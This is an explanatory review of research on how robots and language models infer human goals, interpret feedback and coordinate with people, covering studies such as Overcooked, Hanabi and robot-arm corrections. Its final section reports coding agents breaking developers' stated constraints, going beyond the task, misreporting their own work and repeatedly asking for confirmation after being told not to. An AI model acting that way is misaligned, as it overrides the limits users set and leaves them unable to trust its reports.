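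The two sign-reading learners started with different assumptions. One treated all 2,592 possible ways of behaving on the grid as equally likely. The other assumed that the teacher finds each tile good, bad or neutral, which left 398 possibilities. The second learner was slower because it took praise for a step along the path to mean that the path was good in itself, and it needed more feedback to discover that only the house mattered. So a learner that treats feedback as a sign also needs suitable expectations about what people are likely to want.

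Those expectations are hard to choose because teachers differ. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, although most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task. A designer who wants a learner to interpret feedback "as people mean it" has to allow for both ways of teaching. The participants thought of their pupils as dogs or a child, and might have taught them differently if they had thought they were robots.

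### When the robot has no word for it

A learner that treats feedback as evidence of what someone wants can still misread it if the right answer isn't among the possibilities it considers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this with a robot arm carrying a cup. A woman pushes the arm because it is too close to her. The robot doesn't track distance from people, but it does track the cup's height above the table. Her push happens to lower the cup a little, so the robot infers that she wants it lower.

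The robot chooses paths with a low cost. The cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height, added up along the path. A standard learning rule changes the weights $\hat\theta$ after a push:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)].$$

Here $\Phi(\xi_R)$ and $\Phi(\xi_H)$ are the feature totals for the robot's original path and the path after the push, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the push lowers the cup, the total for height falls, so the weight on height goes up and the robot keeps the cup lower from then on. The rule assumes that every push is about features the robot already measures.

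Bobu and colleagues have the robot check this assumption by asking how efficient the push was. They compare the effort $u_H$ that the person made with the smallest effort $u_H^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push. This $\hat\beta$ is an estimate of the rationality parameter from inverse planning, made separately for each correction. Suppose there are only two directions, sideways and down. The woman pushes with a force of 10 sideways and 2 down. If she had only wanted the cup lower, a force of 2 straight down would have been enough, so $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 100) = 0.01$. Somebody who pushes with a force of 2 down and 0.5 sideways gets $\hat\beta = 4$. The first push makes little sense as an attempt to lower the cup,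 and the second makes a lot.

Using sample pushes from 12 people, the robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerned something its model includes. The robot learns from the push as usual if this probability is close to 1, and learns almost nothing if it is close to 0.

Twelve people then corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant concept, the cautious version ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people wanted than the standard one. When it had the concept, the two versions didn't detectably differ. With the cautious robot, people also reported less unintended learning, such as changes to parts of the task that had been right before. But they didn't rate it as significantly better at understanding how they wanted the task done.

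That is a fair assessment, because the cautious robot doesn't understand the woman's push either, and only avoids drawing the wrong conclusion. A person would have moved away from her. To infer that it should do the same, the robot needs the concept of personal space, which it won't get by weighing the evidence about tables and cups better. Still, someone correcting a robot would probably rather it sometimes learned nothing than learned something false that she then had to undo.

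### What silence means

Many learning methods take a lack of feedback as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption is safe. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into holes of matching colours, and pushed the arm towards the right hole when they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, a poor robot would have succeeded in a quarter of its attempts and a good one in three quarters. The arm's motion was legible (exaggerated to reveal its goal early), predictable or deliberately misleading. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

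People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the good one's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot and miss more of its mistakes. People also interrupted 9.8% of the good robot's successful moves, compared with 2.0% of the poor one's. When the motion was legible or predictable, they stepped in earlier if the robot was good. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

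However, the published figures are inconsistent. The poor robot was on course to fail 48 times in 64. If people let 11.3% of those failures pass and interrupted 2.0% of the successes, about 26% of the moves they left alone were failures, but the reported figure is 4.1%. For the good robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the reported figure is 7.1%. If the labels "good" and "poor" were swapped in the results, the calculations give 3.7% and 8.5%, much closer to the reported 4.1% and 7.1%. People would then have been more lenient with the good robot, as the researchers had expected. Until someone checks the data, it seems safest to conclude only that a robot's record changes how people correct it.

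Even this limited conclusion matters for a machine that learns from corrections. It can't assign a fixed meaning to silence, because the same person may let a mistake pass with one robot and stop another as soon as its arm drifts. To interpret silence well, it would need some idea of what the person expects from it, which is a kind of observer model. (The sign-reading learners that Ho and colleagues built ignored silence altogether, which is safe but wastes information.)

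Legible motion had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting, and it didn't clearly lead them to step in earlier. With only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Another likely reason is that, with legible and predictable motion, people waited to step in until an average of only 4% to 16% of the path remained, which was too late for legibility to make much difference. Legible motion should help more when a late correction has worse consequences, for instance when the robot is carrying something that could spill.

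### Showing people what the robot has learned

People may also give better feedback if they know what the machine has inferred so far about their goals. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a game with 135 students. Each student commanded three robot scouts crossing an unknown map and knew how much four goals mattered: saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts had to infer these priorities from whether the student accepted or rejected their proposed routes.

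All the scouts used the same pragmatic learner. It assumed that people accept proposals that suit their goals and choose the combination of answers that will best correct the scouts' estimate of those goals. The three groups of students differed only in the explanations they received. One group saw only the proposals. Another also got a sentence about each route's main benefit. The third got a fuller account of each route's benefits and drawbacks, and of how the scouts' estimate of the goals was changing.

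By the end, the rank correlation between the scouts' estimate of the goals' importance and their true importance was 0.2 with proposals without explanations, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. This means the scouts put roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. The learner was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the students, who gave more useful answers when they knew why the scouts had proposed a route.

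Students also estimated what the scouts currently believed about the goals, which is close to the direct test of predictability that studies of human-like inference usually leave out. Their estimates didn't improve during the game with bare proposals, but became more accurate with brief explanations and more accurate still with full ones. So a machine can reason about its teacher in a fairly sophisticated way and still be opaque to that teacher if it shows only its proposed actions. Games with full explanations took about 32 minutes on average, compared with 21 for bare proposals, and full explanations didn't make students trust the scouts significantly more.

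Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the pragmatic learner with a literal one, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of inference is better. A literal learner might have done as well, given Milli and Dragan's results with human teachers. Yuan and colleagues' experiment does suggest that the scouts' explanations helped students teach them, whatever method the scouts used to learn.

### Correcting a language model

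People regularly give colleagues and students specific, helpful feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feedback by Design* that people mostly don't do the same for language models, even though the models can understand corrections in ordinary words. The paper cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong" or "the flow is not natural".

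To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots. They identified four barriers: a lack of common ground, and difficulty in checking the answers, communicating what was wrong, and giving enough information. They then built an interface with six aids aimed at these barriers. Twenty people gave more and better feedback with the aids than with ordinary ChatGPT. As with the scouts, changing what the machine showed and asked for was enough to improve the teaching.

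Vague feedback would be less of a problem if models could work out what it referred to. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this by planting errors in a model's answers and varying the feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 81.7% of the answers with no feedback, 84.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when told what the problem was. In one of the four categories, it did worse when told only that the answer was wrong (79.6%) than with no feedback (84.8%). A language model wrote the feedback, and real people's phrasing may contain more clues. But the small gain from "wrong" suggests that the shortest corrections people give often don't help the model much.

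A model that isn't sure what somebody wants can ask. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience each worked on a software task with one of three coding agents. More clarifying questions could improve the interaction, but they also made it feel like more work. An agent that correctly infers the answer to a question saves the person that effort. This is perhaps the most practical argument for good goal inference in these systems, though the inference needn't be human-like.

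Some newer interfaces leave the model less to infer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) compares sending a model a message about a mistake with editing the faulty passage and having the model continue from there. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a tool that lets people comment on a particular part of an agent's plan or rearrange the plan themselves. When a person rewrites a faulty sentence, the model doesn't have to infer which sentence she meant, but it still has to infer whether she would want the same change elsewhere.

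## Experiments on teamwork and shared conventions

Suppose the man has put down the salad and is walking back up the hall as the robot comes towards him with the plates. Each can step left or right.

| | Robot steps to its left | Robot steps to its right |
|---|---|---|
| Man steps to his left | They pass | They block each other |
| Man steps to his right | They block each other | They pass |

Each knows what the other wants, so better goal inference won't help. The trouble is that there are two equally good ways to pass, and nothing in the table favours either. If the man steps left with probability $p$ and the robot with probability $q$, they pass with probability

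$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Suppose a man and a robot are walking towards each other, and each must step left or right to pass. If both toss a coin, they pass half the time. If both step left nine times in ten, they pass 82% of the time. But if the man steps left nine times in ten and the robot steps right just as often, they pass only 18% of the time, although neither habit is unreasonable. The robot would do better to toss a coin than to follow a strong habit the man doesn't share.

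### What stands out

People often do better than chance at coordinating without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they pick the same number from 1 to 100 without talking. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of choices win, yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points because they stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. When two people have to match on heads or tails, they mostly succeed by choosing heads.

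According to the philosopher David Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem that has several possible solutions, and it sustains itself once people follow it. If everyone in a house keeps left, for example, each person has a reason to keep left too.

When a convention is already established, a robot only needs to behave compatibly with it, so a robot with a fixed rule to keep left gets past the man as well as any person would. In a new situation, the robot has no rule to follow and has to work out which option the man will think is the obvious one. Human-like inference could help here, because a robot would tend to choose as the man does if the same things stood out to both of them.

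### Language models and focal points

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. When players were rewarded for matching their partner's answer, models paired with copies of themselves matched 72% of the time, and people paired with other people matched 31% of the time. When players were rewarded for giving different answers, the models still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

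The models probably match so well largely because they are copies. Even with no reward for matching, they gave the same answers more often than people did, and pairs of different models matched less often. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy or a person changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. The 72% doesn't tell us how often a model would match a person, because two groups can each be very consistent and still fail to coordinate with each other, as in the hall.

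Aharon and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. When asked to coordinate, the models agreed with one another about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions, and clearly less often on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models leaned towards central options, whereas people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to or above the human level. More reasoning didn't help. When one model deliberated for longer, it often ended up picking the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled.

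These scores also measure agreement within a group, but another part of the study paired models with the recorded choices of real people. In the game, two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With the larger of two OpenAI models as partner, the people would have earned 32.0 points on average and the model 28.5. With the smaller model, the people would have earned only 18.8, while the model would still have earned 28.5. Telling the smaller model to choose what would stand out to a human raised the people's earnings to 26.4 and cut its own to 24.3. A sense of what people find obvious seems to help here, at least for a weak model.

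People may well play differently if they know that their partner is a machine, and recorded choices can't show how they would play. *Human Trust of AI Agents*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, cites an experiment with a number-guessing game in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. The result shows that people adjust their guesses to the kind of opponent they think they have, although the game isn't about coordination.

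### Two natural conventions

The man in the hall might reason that stepping left is the natural thing to do, while the robot reasons just as confidently that stepping right is. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem among language models playing a small game. One player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. She can remove a wall to show it to her partner, Bob, for a 5-point penalty, or she can switch a light on or off with no penalty. The pair gains 10 points if Bob then guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrongly.

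If Bob interprets the light as Alice intended with probability $p$ and always guesses, using the light earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so the light is better only if $p$ is above 0.75. Two strangers with no agreed code have no reason to expect that. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled on "light on" for the cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated "light on" as the natural sign for the dog. Two much smaller models usually removed the wall. Greater capability and more reasoning had mixed effects, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

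The failure looks much like the human habit of predicting what others will think from what one would think oneself. People who do this get no warning when the other person thinks differently. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, but it also made them too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

### Cooking with a self-taught partner

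The best-known test with real people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues had pairs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and dish it up. Each soup earned 20 points, and a game lasted 400 time steps. There were five kitchens, including one so tight that the cooks easily collided and another where neither cook could make soup alone.

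Some of the agents learned by self-play or by playing with a population of other learning agents. To train a human-aware agent, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, about 16 games for each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to build a program that imitated human play, and trained the agent to work with it. They used the other half to build a second such program, which took the place of a person in the tests.

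The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The human-aware agent did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

Self-play has produced champions at competitive games like Go, but it fails in the cooperative kitchen game because an agent benefits from an opponent's mistakes and not from a partner's. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent would score 3 points against one, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, an agent that plans for a perfect partner would score 8 points with one, but gets 1 when the human makes a different choice.

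Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent did better than both self-taught types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. In some kitchens, a person and the human-aware agent scored significantly more than two people had.

Carroll and colleagues suggest, from watching the games, that much of the human-aware agent's advantage came from adapting to its partner. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-taught agents relied on everyone going round in a particular direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent, when carrying onions,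 tended to fit its route around the person's. Real people also adapted by learning to keep out of the way of agents that didn't yield. The stand-in couldn't learn this, which probably explains why the human-aware agent's lead shrank with real people.

A partner can also adapt too much. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of people with groups of language models in a game where the players' separate numbers had to add up to a target. The models changed their numbers excessively. Someone trying to coordinate with such a partner would have to keep readjusting to its changes, a problem Klein and colleagues warned about with adaptive machines in general.

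No agent in the Overcooked study had to infer a goal. The human-aware agent had learned to respond to typical human moves from a rough imitation of human play. Another agent, which planned ahead, depended heavily on how accurately it could model its partner. It worked well when it had an exact model, but got stuck in loops when it planned with one imitation of human play and was partnered with the other.

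### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitation of human play had helped only because it was erratic and so exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents hadn't solved the problem, but they didn't rule it out.

A later experiment makes that explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with a collection of self-play agents and with copies of them saved earlier in training. The earlier copies were presumably less skilled, so the new agent had to work with partners with varied styles and skill. In a similar cooking game, it scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play, with an ordinary population of agents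 or with a model that imitated human play. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

So an agent can become a good partner for people without any information about people, which is a serious problem for the view that teamwork requires human-like inference. It is less clear that training with varied partners works better than training with a *good* model of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitations trained on the Overcooked recordings with the recordings themselves. It found that the imitations missed part of the range of human play, such as how the two cooks divided up the deliveries, so an agent that trains only with such an imitation is unprepared for some ordinary people.

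### Removing arbitrary conventions

A different remedy is to stop agents from forming private codes. In a simple example, two agents are rewarded only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers look alike and give a reward of 10, and the tenth gives 9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and get 10. Two agents that trained separately have probably settled on different ones, and they get 10/9 on average, or about 1.1. They would do far better with the lever that gives 9, because it is unique and both can pick it out.

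The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) leads agents to this choice. During training, it shuffles the labels for one of the partners, so that an agreement such as "the third lever" can't survive. In symbols, the agents look for a pair of strategies that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $J$ is the pair's expected score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged.

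Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players build piles of cards in order, and each hint must point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary self-play leads to conventions such as "hinting red means play the second card", which nobody outside the pair could guess. Other-play shuffles the colours for one player. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that the resulting agents tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this", which a newcomer might well work out. These agents also scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

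The literal learner in the grass example still assumes that people are pursuing a goal. Off-belief learning drops even that assumption at its first level. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint of "red" means only that these cards are red. At the second level, the agent interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them, and so on. The first level needs no shared convention, so it should be safe to use with strangers, but it ignores anything that a partner's choice of hint might imply.

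### How much people leave unsaid

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each card played in Hanabi was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. By this measure, the cards played by human pairs from an online community should have failed 31.4% of the time, but they failed only 5.3% of the time. First-level agents took few risks, with an expected failure rate of 7.8% and an actual rate of 6.3%. Fifth-level agents came much closer to people, with an expected rate of 24.1% and an actual rate of 2.4%.

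The fifth-level agents still don't do everything human players do. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe a move called the finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different one. When people played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card, the chance of failure was 69.6% if the hints were taken literally, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. The community teaches this convention, so a machine that reasoned exactly like an intelligent newcomer would still need to learn it, as newcomers do. But a team can do without it, since the fifth-level agents averaged 24.2 points out of 25, compared with 18.5 for the human pairs.

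The most direct evidence about inference in teamwork comes from Fukushima and colleagues' reanalysis of 2,040 older games between 228 people and three rule-based programs. One program, Outer, gave informative hints without considering what the human would do with them. Intentional chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the human. Full did the same and also interpreted the human's hints as signals to play or discard. Each person played with a randomly chosen program in each game.

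People chose cards with similar literal risks with all three programs, from 38% to 41%, but they failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full. Of the 21 people who had played at least three games with both Outer and Intentional, 20 beat the literal odds by more with Intentional. All 22 who had played at least three with both Outer and Full beat them by more with Full, so the difference wasn't due to better players happening to get the better programs.

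Intentional's advantage over Outer comes from an observer model, which predicts how the person will act on a hint. Full also infers what the person's own hints mean, but this brought no clear further benefit to the people playing with it. It did help Full with its own plays, which failed 15.4% of the time when the literal chance of failure was 32.3%. Intentional's plays almost never failed because it hardly ever played a risky card, which may be the better policy in a game that ends after three failures. Part of the benefit of Intentional and Full may also come from pointing out playable cards more often than Outer did, since a person who just played whatever card the hint had touched would have done better with them.

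People may care about more than the score when they judge a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi partners to ones trained with reinforcement learning, although the scores were similar.

### Staying close to human play

An agent can also keep to human conventions by imitating them wherever the task gives it no reason to do otherwise. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a person would choose action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the value of that action. The agent chooses probabilities $\pi$ to maximise

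$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where the second term is a penalty that grows as its choices depart from human ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people in the hall step left 90% of the time. If left and right are worth the same to the robot, it also steps left 90% of the time. If a spill on the floor makes stepping right worth 3 units more, and $\lambda = 1$, it steps right 69% of the time. So the robot follows people's habits unless another action is worth much more.

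Researchers have used this kind of penalty in chess and in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. The chess results show that a program can play strongly while keeping its moves close to human ones, but they bear only indirectly on teamwork because a chess player has no partner. Diplomacy is more relevant, since players need allies who understand their moves. Carroll and colleagues describe a related method that mixes imitation with self-play. They note that its main assumption is that people have already settled on a convention and the agent only has to join it.

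This approach, known as human-regularised play, makes an agent's *behaviour* human-like. The agent doesn't need to infer anything from what people do, including why they keep left. But it needs recordings of the right people, and it will copy their bad habits along with their useful ones.

### Adding theory of mind to a teammate

All of these methods shape behaviour through training. With language models, researchers can easily take a more direct approach. They can add a step in which the agent works out what its partner is thinking, and see whether the team improves. Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs, intentions and feelings theory of mind.

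Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers in an Overcooked-style kitchen with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Some versions of the agent inferred their partner's state of mind from the partner's actions and messages. This inference step had no significant effect on the team's performance, but it improved people's understanding of the agent and made them feel that it understood them better. In the fast-moving kitchen, people relied mainly on the agent's actions. Most thought that talking added to their workload, and teams did worse when both partners could send messages.

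*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) takes these results as support for the view that good collaboration requires mutual adaptation but not a machine with theory of mind. Results from one small model in one kitchen are too limited to establish that. The gain in understanding is still interesting, because the main claim covers both anticipating a machine and scoring well with it, and here people got better at anticipating the machine without scoring better.

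*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of improving a language model's theory of mind on GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both now old. All four raised scores on standard tests with stories and questions, but none significantly improved results on practical tasks with simulated users, such as mathematics, coding and editing documents. On one set of questions, the best version of GPT-4o scored 83.4%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The methods improved GPT-4o's ratings in conversations about emotional problems, but when 100 people compared the models' replies in such conversations, the gains were often too small for them to notice.

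The choice of tasks may be one reason for such null results. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises a series of studies in ASIST, a US defence research programme, for testing helpers that had theory of mind on problems that teams could solve, perhaps optimally, without it. The same may be true of kitchen tasks, where fetching the last onion a pot needs is usually a good idea whatever the other cook intends.

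### Building with hidden goals

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this problem by giving each partner information the other lacks. A person and a robot arm built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each knew what the finished structure should look like only from their own side. They took turns to place or remove pieces, and could talk.

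The robot infers a person's goal using a version of inverse planning. For each of four goals the person might have, a language model predicts what somebody with that goal would do, then compares the prediction with what the person did. The robot uses the result to update its belief about the person's goal. Other parts of the system plan the next move and interpret speech, and an ordinary program checks that each move is physically possible.

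Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. All five finished the task with the full system, in 5.2 steps on average, and with the version that lacked the inference step, in 6.4. The third version had learned by self-play and couldn't use dialogue to recover when something went wrong. One person finished with it, and the other four gave up in frustration. The average score on a trust questionnaire was 68.6 before the experiment. Afterwards it was 84.9 for the full system, 81.1 for the version without the inference step and 57.1 for the self-play version.

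Only the gap of 1.2 steps between the first two versions isolates the effect of goal inference, and with five participants it is weak evidence at most. The inference step ran only about twice in each task, and it was easy because the robot already had a list of the possible goals. The robot's belief in the right goal rose as it should, which shows that its inferences were correct. Whether they resembled a person's is unknown, because nobody compared them with what a human partner would have concluded from the same moves.

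The simulation results resemble those from Overcooked but are starker. Two self-play agents finished the structure every time, in five steps, as quickly as any pair in the study. A self-play agent paired with a language-model planner failed in all ten attempts. Two language-model planners succeeded in only six of ten attempts, but all five people had finished the task with a robot that used such a planner, so the people probably did much of the adapting.

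## Evidence from AI systems in everyday use

People choose which everyday tasks to give an AI system, usually by guessing what it can do from the little they have seen. This works fairly well with a new colleague because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can nearly always add up a bill. An AI system that resembles a person in some ways encourages people to guess the same way, and they guess wrong if the resemblance doesn't extend to the next task.

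### Guessing what a language model can do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. They asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, on subjects including law, arithmetic and who has swapped positions in a football match. The survey produced 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

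For most random pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change what people expected of the second, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was more likely to. People generalised consistently enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn the pattern. Given one pair where people's expectations changed and one where they didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time.

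An example from the paper shows how a more capable model can give people worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. No human mathematician has that gap, so a user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of work. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model makes no mistakes, because the user trusts it only with arithmetic. Real models had similar gaps. The largest version of Llama 2 correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, but failed one about whether stabbing somebody or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong.

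Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, fit the models' actual answers. For each question the score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, and $\alpha$ sets how much mistakes matter. Someone with a given $\alpha$ should use the model only when they are more than $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure of it. After rescaling so that a perfect score is 1, GPT-4 did best for users who need to be 50% sure, with 0.569, and it still led at 90%. For users who need to be 99% sure, it came last with 0.379, while a much weaker model, Alpaca, came first with 0.392.

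The reversal is small, and each figure rests on only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of it may be chance. When mistakes are weighted this heavily, the scores depend almost entirely on the questions that a model gets wrong. They therefore mean that, for every model, people would have been a little over 60% sure, on average, of answers that turned out to be wrong. The finding that people would not have foreseen these failures is better supported than the ranking. All eight models are now obsolete, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates for someone who has seen a single answer, so the study is best treated as historical evidence.

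### Expecting a chatbot to choose as a person would

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) studied preferences instead of skill. Participants made their own choices in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for getting close. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each participant's predictions also leaned towards their own choices, showing the habit of predicting others from one's own thinking. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

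When participants predicted other people's choices instead, their predictions leaned towards their own choices about as much but were substantially more accurate. This supports part of the main claim. If people expect a machine to choose as they do, one that does should be easier to predict, even for a beginner. But the experiment was about choices involving money, and the chatbot didn't have to infer anyone's goal from their behaviour. Newer models may also choose differently from GPT-4o.

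He and colleagues show mathematically that making an AI somewhat more like its users can leave them worse off. Suppose a woman loses 10 points if she handles a decision herself, because of the time it takes. If the AI handles it, she loses the square of the distance between its choice and the one she would have wanted. The AI is 7 units away, so she would lose 49 points, but she thinks it is only half that far away and expects to lose about 12. She therefore handles the decision herself and loses 10. Developers then improve the AI until it is 6 units away. She still thinks it is half as far away as it is, so she expects to lose 9 points, hands the decision over, and loses 36. The AI would have to come within about 3 units for her to gain by using it.

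*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next, as if it had one general level of ability. Using the same chatbot window to write letters, check contracts and plan holidays probably encourages this.

### Requests that assistants misread

Assistants also have to guess what people want. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), users expressed an average of 2.91 expectations about a response. The strongest of six models anticipated only around 40% of them, even when it could make far more guesses than there were expectations. Models were better at anticipating how users wanted an answer organised than what practical or task-specific needs they had. It would help to know how many of these expectations a human colleague would guess, since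 people also leave a lot unsaid with each other.

The largest record of misunderstandings comes from programming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly on their own projects rather than test problems. They used a language model to search the logs for moments when a developer objected to or corrected the agent's actions, and found 16,118 well-supported episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. An episode could involve more than one problem.

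| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the project or system | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the task | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

Misreading is clearly a failure of goal inference, and it is common, with about one episode for every five sessions. In 44% of these episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages to click through, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. A human programmer could easily have made the same choice. Some of the agents' errors may therefore be human-like, but nobody tested this by giving people the same requests.

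The most common complaint, that agents did not follow explicit instructions, needs a different explanation. An agent could infer unspoken wishes very well and still have this problem. For example, one agent turned a small database change into a full migration, despite instructions to keep it minimal. Others kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. Klein and colleagues wanted people to be able to set explicit limits on what a machine does, and these agents often failed to keep to such limits.

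The mix of problems also varied by type of tool. Broken constraints made up 49% of the episodes with agents that developers ran from a command line and 32% of those with agents inside a code editor. Misreadings made up 24% and 28%, respectively. The interface isn't necessarily the cause, because developers may use the two for different jobs and the agents themselves differed. But a company that moved its developers from one to the other could see the mix of complaints change even if the agent's ability to infer goals stayed the same.

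The logs are less informative about how easily people can correct an agent. They record a resolution in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those the developer had to push back explicitly. The 91% figure is less bad than it sounds, because an episode is counted only if the developer objected. If a developer quietly fixed the code herself, the misreading doesn't appear in the data. Tang and colleagues found that the overall complaint rate fell over time, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a larger share of the remaining complaints.

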